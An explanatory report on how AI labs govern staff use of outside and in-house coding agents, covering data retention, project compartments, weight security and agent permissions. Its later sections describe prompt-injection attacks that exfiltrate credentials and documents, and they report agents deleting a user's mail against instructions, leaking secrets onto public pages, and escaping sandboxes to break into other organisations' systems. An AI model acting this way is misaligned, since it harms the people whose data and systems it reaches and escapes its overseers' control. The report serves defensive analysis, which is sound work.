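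Anthropic's own rules also affect how risky its tools are for Chinese companies. It does not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it announced that it would also refuse companies elsewhere that are more than half owned by Chinese companies. ByteDance and Alibaba therefore cannot sign a business contract that would stop Anthropic from training on their code, whereas an American bank could sign one with zero data retention. An engineer at ByteDance or Alibaba who wants Claude has to use a reseller or a personal account, which comes with the weakest promises about data. This probably helps explain why ByteDance's rule focuses on accounts that employees buy themselves.

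### Meta

Meta's rules are mainly about what happens to a tool's outputs. In June 2026 The Information described internal guidelines for the company's applied AI engineering division, which is helping to build MetaCode, a tool Meta hopes will replace Claude Code and Codex. Engineers in the division may not use AI outputs to create test tasks or to analyze code, and people still have to review the work, according to The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex*. In one memo Meta told teams to pause some tasks that used the outside models, warning that the models' outputs could get into its training data and cause "serious escalations with partner companies".

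Accidental distillation could easily happen. For example, an engineer might need coding exercises to train MetaCode, each with a problem and automatic checks that decide whether an answer is correct. Claude could write hundreds of these in an afternoon. If Meta then trained MetaCode on them, MetaCode would learn to write solutions that pass Claude's checks, and Meta would have trained its model partly on Claude's work without intending to copy Claude.

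An AI provider might not be able to tell a rival lab's ordinary staff use from deliberate copying. Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen team of collecting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Stan. Kanchwala reports in *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* that Meta at one point had about 60,000 Claude Code users. They would match Alibaba's alleged total after 480 exchanges each, which an engineer who runs an agent all day could reach within days. Almost none of those exchanges would end up in training data, but Anthropic could not tell that from the volume alone.

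The contract terms are a separate problem, though Meta's memo connects the two. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use model outputs to build competing systems, The Decoder reports. Under a strict reading, an engineer who had Claude write the code for MetaCode's menus might break the terms even if Meta never trained a model on that code, because MetaCode competes with Claude Code. Google's Gemini team used Claude Code while building a rival to Claude, which suggests that Anthropic either gives its largest customers different terms or doesn't enforce the strict reading against them.

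The evidence for Meta's motive is the best of the six because reporters saw the documents Meta wrote for its own staff. When asked, Meta said it has clear rules for the responsible use of AI tools. The documents show that cost was also a factor. According to The Decoder, Meta expected to spend billions of dollars on internal AI use in 2026.

A need to save money would lead to company-wide cuts, which came later. In October 2026, The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic's Claude* described efforts at both companies to reduce employees' use of Claude. By then, the number of Claude Code users at Meta had fallen to about 30,000, according to Kanchwala. Fear of contamination explains the narrow rules in one division, but cost better explains a drop of that size.

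### Amazon and Microsoft

In February 2026 Amazon required teams to get formal approval before using outside AI coding tools on code for live products, and recommended its own assistant, Kiro, instead. About 1,500 employees supported a call on an internal forum for Amazon to formally adopt Claude Code, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026). The protest was awkward because Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which makes Claude Code.

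Fear of leaks doesn't explain Amazon's rule well. An assistant used for an experiment can read the same repository as one used for a live product, so a security team worried about the vendor would restrict both. Worries about bugs and compliance better explain a rule about production code. The rule would also give Kiro more users, whose complaints Amazon could use to improve it. Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, says Amazon imposed the ban to improve Kiro, and reported in May that Amazon had lifted it. There is no sign that Anthropic changed how it handled Amazon's code in those three months.

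In December 2025, Microsoft gave thousands of employees access to Claude Code, which quickly became popular. About six months later, it began to cancel most of its direct Claude Code licenses, according to Angelo (2026). Staff in the division that makes Windows, Microsoft 365, Outlook, Teams and Surface had until the end of June to move to GitHub Copilot CLI, Microsoft's own command-line assistant.

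Microsoft's official reason for changing the program its engineers used was to settle on one tool. The Decoder reports that, according to sources, savings at the end of the financial year, which Windows Central notes is June 30, were a major reason. Secrecy seems to have played no part, because staff could still use several Claude models inside GitHub Copilot, which meant Microsoft's code could still reach them.

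Microsoft's second decision, in June 2026, was to stop its employees from using the new Claude Fable 5 in Copilot because Anthropic required data from that model to be kept for at least 30 days, as Hale (2026) reports in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. Other Claude models, which came with zero data retention, stayed available, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) adds that Microsoft's lawyers were reviewing the retention policy at the time.

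This is the clearest case of a company acting on fear of leakage, because the vendor, the staff and the program they used to reach the models all stayed the same. The main relevant difference was how long Anthropic kept the text. Cost might have mattered too, since a new top model is usually expensive, but none of the reports mention it. Anthropic has since relaxed the retention rule for eligible customers, which would remove Microsoft's objection if Microsoft qualifies.

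Microsoft later also cut its planned $1 billion in annual spending on Anthropic's technology by a third, Kanchwala reports.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

No comparable staff policy seems to have leaked from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic make the two coding agents that other companies keep restricting, so their engineers lose less by using only in-house tools. Most public information about these labs' use of rivals' tools concerns vendors that refused to serve them.

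In August 2025 WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic's spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Claude Code, and that this broke Anthropic's terms, which forbid customers to build competing products or train competing models. OpenAI answered that testing rivals' models is standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarks and safety evaluations.

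If Anthropic's account is right, some engineers at OpenAI, a direct rival, used Anthropic's assistant until Anthropic stopped them. Any internal rule OpenAI had at the time didn't prevent this.

xAI's staff reportedly lost access to Claude in the code editor Cursor in January 2026, also because their company competes with Anthropic. Vendors have some grounds for suspicion. In April 2026 Elon Musk, who founded xAI, admitted that it had partly distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder.

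A vendor may also limit access for practical reasons. Google limited Meta's use of Gemini for coding and chatbots because Google lacked the capacity, according to The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026). Capacity limits can affect any large customer, but terms on competing models affect only companies that compete with the vendor. An AI lab that relies on a rival's tool for daily work can lose it whenever the rival decides to enforce those terms.

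### What contracts and hosting can fix

A lab that wants an outside tool can ask for better terms. It can get the vendor to promise not to train on its text, or not to keep it. It may also be able to run the outside model in a cloud that the lab controls. Each of these deals with some of the risks:

| Risk | Promise not to train | Promise not to keep text | Model runs in the lab's own cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
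| The vendor's next model learns from the lab's code | Prevents it, if the vendor keeps its word | Prevents it, if the vendor keeps its word | Prevents it, if no text goes back to the vendor |
| A thief or a curious employee reads stored text at the vendor | No help | Removes most of the risk | Removes it, if no text goes back to the vendor |
| Someone at the vendor reads text while the model is answering | No help | No help | Prevents it |
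| The tool's outputs get into the lab's training data | No help | No help | No help |
| The lab breaks the terms on competing models | No help | No help | No help |
| The vendor withdraws the model | No help | No help | Little help, because the vendor can stop licensing it |

Zero retention clearly persuades some customers, since Microsoft kept the Claude models that came with it and blocked the one that didn't. It also removes most of what a thief could later steal from the vendor. But a lab would struggle to prove that a vendor had broken its promise not to keep data. If the lab's training trick turned up in a rival's next model, the rival could have discovered it independently. The right to sue therefore protects an insight less well than a file of customer records, which a court could recognize as stolen.

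But the vendor has a strong reason to keep its word. Microsoft alone planned to pay Anthropic $1 billion a year, and few individual insights would be worth losing that revenue. This incentive offers less protection against one dishonest employee, or against a foreign intelligence service that has broken into the vendor's systems.

Hosting the model itself removes more of a lab's risk, but few labs can do this fully. Google sells Claude through its own cloud, and Gerstenhaber (2026) announced in *Claude Fable 5* that customers there could use Fable 5 from June. Amazon also sells Claude, so both companies could in principle serve it to their engineers from machines they run themselves. Meta has no comparable cloud business, so if it rented Claude through Google's cloud, it would be trusting Google, another rival, with its code.

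A company that sells a model through its own cloud may not control the data. Microsoft offered Fable 5 to Foundry customers while keeping its own staff from using it because of Anthropic's retention rule. Amazon's data-sharing setting for certain models raises the same problem, so a lab would have to read each model's terms.

None of these arrangements affects how outputs are used once they reach the lab, so the lab still has to track which tool wrote what, or ban outside tools for some tasks, as Meta did. Tracking depends on engineers labeling their work correctly, which is harder when one file contains lines written by a person, an in-house model and a rival's agent.

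Installing another company's open-weight model on the lab's own machines would solve more of these problems. That company would receive no text and could not switch off the lab's copy. But the outputs would still come from someone else's model. ByteDance reportedly forbids its researchers to distill open-source models too, and checks calls to model interfaces to enforce the ban (凤凰网, *字节跳动被指限制员工使用外部AI 知情人士回应*, 2026).

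## What limits remain when a lab uses its own model?

When a lab's engineers use an in-house model, no vendor receives the code and no competitor can withdraw the tool. The model's outputs are also safe to train on, because they don't come from a rival.

A lab that uses its own model often still depends on an outside company, because labs rent much of their computing power. Part of a lab's security boundary may therefore lie in a cloud company's data center. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists cloud infrastructure compromise among six kinds of attack on model weights. A cloud company has less reason than an AI vendor to read a customer's text, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft all rent out computers and also train their own models.

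The other remaining risks are internal. The lab stores what its staff type, its assistant may connect projects that are meant to be separate, and some of the models its staff use are secret.

### Logs and training data

An in-house assistant builds up a detailed record of the lab's research. An outside vendor can promise not to keep a customer's data, but a lab usually has reasons to keep its own logs.

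Safety teams use logs to catch agents that misbehave. Anthropic runs AI classifiers over many of its staff's agent sessions afterward. A second stage discards 95% of the sessions that the first stage flags, and about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. OpenAI has a similar system, and serious alerts page its safety, security and research teams. Colleagues outside a project can therefore end up seeing an engineer's debugging session.

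Labs also reuse the logs to test new models. Before Anthropic let most of its staff run Mythos Preview as an agent, it replayed a week of real prompts from its internal coding agents, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding agent. Such tests gather work from many projects in one place, although the results need not leave the testing system.

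Training on the logs would be riskier, because the lab may also sell the next model, and customers could then extract what it had memorized. The logs would be useful for building a better research assistant, since they record what an expert asked for, which steps the agent took and whether the expert accepted the result. It is unclear how often labs train on them. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The private datasets may or may not include staff sessions.

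Google reportedly trains models on its own code and keeps them inside the company. According to Capital Brief, a business news site, The Information reported that Google DeepMind had formed a team to improve its coding models because its researchers thought Anthropic's tools were better. Google was putting more emphasis on coding models for its own use, which requires training them on its internal code. It can't release those models, but it can use them to improve the ones it does release. heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* and Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) cover the same report, so all three articles rely on one account from unnamed sources.

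The policy makes sense. Google's engineers use in-house libraries and tools that don't appear in public code, so training a model on internal code should help them a lot. Keeping that model inside the company also matches RAND's rule at insight level 2.

The weak point is how Google uses its internal model to improve the public one. If engineers use it to write better training software, nothing it memorized reaches customers. But if it writes coding exercises and Google trains a public model on them, some exercises may contain a reworded internal function. The experiment by Meeus and colleagues suggests that a search for copied text would miss most of these. Google would have to filter the exercises by running the code, or have a model not trained on internal code write them. It is unclear from the reports which route Google uses.

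Other labs face the same problem whenever one model produces training data for another. Anthropic uses Mythos Preview heavily for both coding and generating data. If a model has secret code in its prompt or its own training data and writes training text for the next model, the next model can learn the secret without anyone pasting it into a dataset.

A lab could reduce the harm by holding back each project's logs until the project is public or out of date. This wouldn't suit a training recipe that gives the lab an advantage for years.

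Secrets can also leak when an agent uses outside services. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview very occasionally shared confidential information with employees by putting it on web pages that outsiders could open. Anthropic saw no malicious intent in these sessions and then added filters. The sessions made up fewer than two in a million of the model's completions, but at that rate a lab whose agents produced a million completions a day could still see one or two such pages daily. Running the model in-house doesn't prevent this kind of leak, which depends on what the agent is allowed to connect to.

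### OpenAI's tents

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was using "information tenting", which limits access to a project's material to employees the company has "read in", or cleared for that project. The restrictions cover code, data and even conversations, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Dataconomy (2025) reports that while OpenAI was developing o1, a reasoning model codenamed "Strawberry", only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space.

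The tents made it harder for teams to work together. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing". The same person said OpenAI later briefed more people on the parts they needed without showing them the rest.

OpenAI also moved some of its proprietary technology onto offline computers and blocked internal systems from the internet unless someone had approved the connection. An in-house model needs no outside connection, but on a fully offline computer it would have to run locally.

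The evidence for this is one newspaper story that other outlets summarized. Its sources were "several people close to" OpenAI, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. They said OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and moved faster after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI accused it of distilling from OpenAI's own. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and no specific incident had prompted them.

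DeepSeek can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI released o1 in 2024, before DeepSeek's model came out. Tents also do nothing to prevent distillation, which only requires the outputs of a product anyone can use, though they do protect algorithmic insights.

Other labs may give their own staff more access to sensitive information. Anthropic redacted parts of the public version of its risk report to protect commercial secrets, but let its technical employees read those parts. This is one document, and Anthropic may guard its training recipes more closely.

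### How an assistant gets through the walls

The accounts of OpenAI's tents don't mention AI assistants, but RAND's warning about assistants that search the whole codebase applies to any compartment that works by limiting which files each person can open.

Many assistants find relevant code with an index. A program cuts every file into short passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When an engineer asks a question, the program converts it the same way and adds the closest passages to the prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer. The program needed permission to read every file to build the index, so the engineer can get answers based on files they don't have permission to read. Security engineers call a program that can be used this way a confused deputy.

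The remedy is to give the assistant only the access its user has. Each passage in the index keeps the label of the file it came from, and the search drops passages from files the user can't open before it ranks the rest. An agent that opens files does so under the user's account, so the file system gives it no more access than the user has.

The search has to apply the filter before the model reads anything. If a lab instead showed the model everything and instructed it not to reveal certain projects, a user could still get the model to reveal them by rephrasing the question, because models don't follow instructions perfectly.

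Anything the assistant writes also needs a label. Under the strict rule, an output takes on the labels of everything that went into it, and only people cleared for all of those labels may read it.

### Two projects and one assistant

A hypothetical lab has two secret projects. The 12 people on Heron have found a new rule for updating a model's weights that cuts training costs by 15%. The 9 people on Quarry are developing a way to generate mathematics problems for training. Priya, a research lead, belongs to both. Everyone uses the same in-house assistant.

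Ben, who works only on Quarry, asks the assistant: "Our test runs stall after about 3,000 steps. Has anyone here fixed this?" The search returns the five closest passages in the codebase. Three come from Quarry and shared code, and two come from Heron. One of the Heron passages is a note that reads "new update rule cures the stall, 15% cheaper overall". The assistant explains the rule to Ben and offers to add it to his script.

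Ben has asked a reasonable question and received a good answer, and no one has attacked anything or broken a rule. But he now knows Heron's main result, and if he accepts the offer, the code will be in Quarry's folder, where eight more people can read it.

If the assistant inherits Ben's access, the search drops both Heron passages. It finds some general advice about stalled runs, and Ben spends a week on a problem the lab has already solved. Keeping Heron in a separate compartment would cause this duplicated work even in a lab that had no AI tools. Priya, who can see both projects, might notice and ask Heron's team whether Ben can have the fix.

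Documents that the assistant drafts need labels too. Priya asks it to draft a plan for a training run that combines the two projects. Because the plan draws on both, it gets both labels, and she is the only one of the 20 who may read it. If she saves it in Quarry's folder and the system doesn't enforce the labels, Ben's next search may find it. If the system does enforce them, she can't share the plan with anyone until she removes the details of one project or someone approves an exception. As labels accumulate, fewer people can read each document, so the lab needs someone with the authority to remove labels.

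Inherited access protects some of the places where Heron's secret can end up better than others:

| Where Heron's secret can end up | Does inherited access keep it from Ben? |
|---|---|
| The search index | Yes, if the search drops Heron's passages before the model reads them |
| Files that an agent opens | Yes, if the agent runs under Ben's account and has no wider access of its own |
| The assistant's saved notes and transcripts | Only if they carry the labels of everything that went into them |
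| A message such as "2 results hidden" | No, because Ben learns that another team has worked on his problem |
| The weights of an assistant trained on all the lab's code | No, because the weights can't sort what they have learned by project |

The last row is the hardest to deal with. If the lab trains its assistant on the whole codebase, the model may write Heron's update rule into Ben's script without any search. The lab could leave secret projects out of the training data, but the assistant would then be least helpful on the most important projects. It could also train a separate copy for each project.

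Separate copies would suit the tents but make the weights harder to protect, because each copy is another large file in another place, with its own administrators. A lab can instead run one model on one well-guarded service and connect each project to it, as long as the service doesn't carry notes from one project to another. Offline systems can't reach that service, so the lab has to bring the model inside them, which is roughly what RAND's top level requires.

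### Using a model and holding its weights

Labs use their best models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Anthropic then offered it only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Employees can use their lab's own model without having its weights. Their programs send text to an internal service and get text back, while the weights stay on the server. The lab can log the requests, limit them and close an employee's account. Someone who copied the weights could run the model anywhere, remove its safeguards with further training and pass it on, and the lab could not switch it off.

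In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. They used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The route was open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Closing the route ended the access because no one had taken any model weights.

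Anthropic restricts access to the model's weights much more tightly than access to the service. According to Anthropic, a second employee must approve each request for access to the weights, and only company-managed, approved devices can log in to the systems that hold them. Users of privileged accounts must log in again every hour. Software also blocks anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's boundary.

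These measures are not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic's best protection against them is to keep their number small.

A lab could apply the same logic to the service, but it wants thousands of people to use the model there. If each account has a probability p of falling into the wrong hands in a given year, and the accounts are independent, the chance that at least one of n accounts does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a hypothetical p of 0.1%, a lab with 50 users has about a 5% chance of losing control of at least one account that year, and a lab with 2,000 users has an 86% chance. A stolen account usually gives a thief only a few days of use and no access to the weights, but a few days with a model that can break into well-protected systems might be enough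 to do serious damage.

Employees can misuse the model too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that an internal model gives a malicious insider a more powerful tool and is itself worth stealing. Labs also keep "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards so that staff can test what a model can do. An insider with an ordinary account could even try to distill the model through the service, though an employer should notice a campaign as large as the one Anthropic blamed on Alibaba.

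Delaney and colleagues think outsiders would probably find an internal model's weights no easier to steal than a public model's, and perhaps harder. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay by attacksurfaceai, who also worked on that guide, argues that internal models still need stronger protection because losing one could do more harm. It proposes that each lab list all its internal models, including those trained to misbehave for safety research, and hold any that are riskier than its best public model to a standard close to RAND's level 4. It estimates that labs are now at about level 3.

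### Who may use a new model, and when

Anthropic used to let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training showed that a version was ready. Anthropic changed this for Mythos Preview because the model had improved so much that the company worried about what it might do to internal systems. For 24 hours, only a small group could use it, and no one could run it in agent tools such as Claude Code.

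During that time, staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen sets of tests. They replayed the week of internal prompts, checked whether the model would hide its abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights, which it refused. They combined the results into one recommendation. Research leaders reviewed it and lifted the block, and the first version became available to staff on February 24, 2026.

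The review did not catch the most worrying behavior, which appeared only after the block had ended. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. The company said the review missed problems because it was short, very long sessions were difficult to imitate, and the small test group couldn't try as many kinds of task as the whole staff would.

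The last problem is that small tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something reckless in one of every 10,000 sessions. If 30 testers run 10 sessions each, they have a 3% chance of seeing it happen at least once. If 2,000 employees do the same, the chance is 86%. Replaying old prompts adds many more cases, but a replay can't show everything the model would have done on a live system. A lab that wants to find rare failures therefore needs many users, who are exposed to those failures before anyone understands them. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals and more realistic tests.

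OpenAI restricted internal use of its model Astra in August 2026. Some weeks earlier, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" hacking ability, the top level of its safety framework. That framework requires extra protection for a Critical model even if the company never releases it. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal activity with Astra that did not meet its new security rules.

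Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new systems first. It encrypted the saved copies of the model and narrowed access to them. It also required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it as a coding agent, then restricted that use for an initial period before expanding it. OpenAI hasn't published how long that period lasted or how many people had access. It released Astra to the public on September 3, less than four weeks after the announcement.

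Labs don't open every internal model to all staff. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers two internal models, Model 1 and Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Model 2 is more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic did not expect to deploy Model 1 widely even inside the company, according to thezvi's commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

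Few other details are public. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs disclose, among other things, roughly how many employees can use each internal model, how senior they are and whether access comes in tiers. Delaney and colleagues also want labs to report the number of people in each tier, but confidentially to regulators, because describing the defenses against insiders could help an insider get around them.

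### Secrecy gates and safety gates

Access restrictions that protect a secret and those that protect against a dangerous model can look the same to an engineer waiting for access. A lab lifts a secrecy restriction for an individual employee when it decides that person needs to know, but it lifts a safety restriction for a large group at once when the model passes its tests.

| Gate | Purpose | What opens it |
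|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tents | Secrecy | Clearance for the project |
| Google's reported rule against releasing models trained on its own code | Secrecy | Nothing, as far as the reports show |
| Anthropic's 24-hour review | Safety | Approval by research leaders |
| OpenAI's alignment tests and restricted first period for Astra | Safety | Passing the tests, then the end of the period |
| Anthropic's second approval for access to weights | Both | A colleague's approval, for each request |
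| OpenAI's encryption of Astra's saved copies | Both | Authorization to use the weights |

Protecting model weights guards against both commercial loss and misuse, because a thief could sell the lab's work and also use the model for attacks. In public, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly cite the risk of attacks. They also have a commercial incentive to protect the weights, so their stated reasons don't show how strict the rules would be if the models were harmless.

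Safety gates seem to delay staff use of a new model by days or weeks, whereas a secrecy gate can last as long as the project stays secret. The published safety gates apply only to the newest model, so engineers can keep using the previous one in the meantime. Engineers outside a secret project's tent have no equivalent substitute, because an older model can't supply the project's secrets.

The two kinds of gate can also conflict. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, and its system examines the model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft or sabotage. If the rule covers work inside a tent, the monitoring system has to read the tent's secrets, and the people it alerts may have to read them too. Clearing one reviewer for each project might not be enough, because OpenAI expects its teams to pause a seriously suspicious activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes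 that the alarm was false. On a small project, the only cleared people awake at the time might be the engineers whose agent set off the alarm.

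## What may an AI agent do inside a lab's systems?

Pausing an agent within 30 minutes of an alarm prevents harm only if the agent can't do much in those 30 minutes. That depends on its permissions, which set what it may read, change, run and connect to.

Telling an agent what not to do gives much weaker protection than restricting its permissions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with access to her email. According to Krebs on Security, she had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting the messages in her inbox and she couldn't stop it from her phone. Her instruction was only text in the model's prompt, whereas a separate program enforces permissions. If the agent's account has no right to delete mail, the mail server refuses the request, whatever the model generates.

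### Six layers of permission

Every program on a lab's network runs under an account, which it proves with credentials such as passwords, keys or temporary tokens. An agent can use its user's account, which keeps it out of projects the user can't open but gives it access to everything the user can, including files unrelated to the task. Or the lab can give the agent its own account with narrower access, which the lab can close without locking out the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* suggests that the answer may be a mix of the two. In Cowork, its agent for office work, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs, and that machine gets a token that works for one session.

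The web version of Claude Code goes further by never giving the agent the real key to the user's code on GitHub, so the agent can't leak it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a go-between program that holds the real key, while the agent has only a limited one. The program checks each of the agent's requests before attaching the real key. For instance, it checks that the agent is changing the right branch (a separate line of edits to the project).

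File permissions control reading and writing separately. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Claude Code's sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach, lets the agent write only inside the project folder but read more widely. This protects the engineer's other files from damage, but a lab that cares about secrecy also has to consider what the agent can read.

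Rules on commands are harder to write, because a single command can start a script that does almost anything. Some commands, such as printing a line of text, are harmless enough to run without asking the user. For the rest, Google describes a "policy engine" that checks each proposed action against fixed rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). A sandbox helps because its limits also apply to every script and program that a command starts.

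Network permissions usually take the form of an allow-list, which blocks every address not on it. Anthropic learned that approving an address also approves everything the service behind it can do. Its Cowork agent must contact Anthropic's own servers to work, and an outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Cowork upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox had worked correctly, since the address was on the list. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. A lab that lets its agents download libraries from a public code-hosting site faces the same problem, because people also use these sites to publish code.

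File and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent can send out any file it can read, and without file limits, a hijacked agent could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

Research agents also need a limit on computing power, which matters much less for an agent that builds web pages. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that labs have robust tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorized training runs. Charnock and colleagues worry that an agent with unauthorized access to chips could keep operating without anyone knowing. They also cite METR's finding that developers differ in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power.

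The last layer is human approval, for actions that a lab wants neither to allow in advance nor to forbid.

### One experiment overnight

Suppose the engineer whose training run kept crashing now uses an in-house agent. At 6 p.m. the engineer asks it to test, on a small copy of the model, whether a lower learning rate cures the crash without making the model worse, and to leave a report by morning. The lab in this example has strict but plausible rules:

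| What the agent tries | Layer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the training script and error log | Files | It succeeds, because both are in the project folder |
| Looks for the same fault in another team's logs | Identity | The file system refuses, because the engineer has no access to them either |
| Edits the settings and runs a one-minute test | Commands | The sandbox runs it without asking anyone |
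| Downloads a library for drawing charts | Network | The public site is off limits, so the agent takes an older version from the lab's internal store and spends 20 minutes adapting its code |
| Opens a new paper about learning rates | Network | The sandbox blocks the address, and the agent carries on without the paper |
| Starts eight runs, each on 64 chips for three hours | Compute | The total is 1,536 chip-hours and the cap is 500, so the agent starts two runs, which use 384 |
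| Requests a bigger budget for the other six runs | Approval | It asks at 9 p.m., and the engineer sees the request at 9 a.m. |
| Adds the fix to the training code that all teams share | Approval | A colleague reviews it the next afternoon |

By morning the agent has finished two of the eight runs. Most of the delay came from one request that nobody was awake to answer, and the engineer could have avoided this by setting a bigger budget the evening before. The refusal to open the other team's logs may have wasted more time, if that team had already found the cause, but neither the agent nor the engineer can know.

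The engineer would probably complain most about the blocked paper, since reading something that anyone can read seems harmless.

### Why a public web page can be a risk

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) warns about combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He argues that prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the user's request, the contents of files and the text of web pages as one long sequence. The model has learned to follow instructions in text, and it can't reliably tell which ones came from its user.

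The risk depends on the agent's permissions. An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text through which the attacker can reach it, and can communicate with the outside. A lab can prevent this by removing any one of the three.

A research agent needs the lab's private data to be useful. It often also has access to untrusted content and a way to send data out, because it reads papers, public code and datasets that strangers wrote and needs a connection to fetch them. A single web-browsing tool provides both because, as Willison points out, any tool that can make a web request can also pass information to whoever receives it. So the agent in the example, which already had the lab's training code, would have had all three as soon as it could open the paper.

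A lab could have one agent read the web without access to any secrets and pass notes to a second agent that has access to secrets but no internet connection. Anthropic sees value in this, but warns that it can backfire if the second agent trusts the notes because they came from another agent and not directly from the web. The first agent also has to be told what to look for, and a search for a fix to a very specific fault reveals something about the lab's training run.

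Filters that detect malicious instructions are another option. Willison distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Models have become much harder to fool since he wrote this. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. That may be good enough for most companies, but a lab with secrets worth billions has to expect attackers who will try 100 times.

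Untrusted text can also arrive through the user. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee what looked like a colleague's request to run a prompt in Claude Code. One step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. When the researcher repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. There was nothing unusual for a filter to detect, because the instruction seemed to come from the user. Only limits on the agent's access to files or the network would have stopped it. The researcher then shared the prompt on the company's internal chat, where someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read those messages.

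### Approval by habit

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change, command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each one, though the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve most of them too. Experienced users were about twice as likely as new users to let the agent proceed without asking, but they also interrupted it more often while it worked.

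Anthropic then added the sandbox, where the agent works mostly without asking for permission. This cut permission requests by 84%, so a session that once produced 100 requests would now produce about 16, and each of those probably gets more attention.

Anthropic later built "auto mode", in which a separate model decides whether to approve a command. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. If an agent ran 1,000 commands overnight, ten of them overeager, auto mode would stop about eight of the ten, let two through and block four harmless commands by mistake. A person who spent five seconds on each command would need 83 minutes. Anthropic doesn't say how many overeager actions a tired person would miss, so the comparison with human approval is incomplete. It has nevertheless made auto mode the default on Claude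 Code's Pro, Max and Team plans, as Willison notes.

These figures describe users of a commercial product, and engineers at a lab may be more careful than the average user, or in more of a hurry. Anthropic recommends auto mode as an extra protection inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one. But according to Charnock and colleagues, only some of Anthropic's internal agents run in sandboxes, with lists of approved websites as another control.

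### When the walls failed

In the summer of 2026, three labs' models reached the open internet from test environments:

- In July, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, which led to the Hugging Face break-in.
- Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the live systems of three organizations. It had not noticed these incidents at first.
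- In August, news outlets reported that one of Meta's models had reached the internet and compromised another company's systems.

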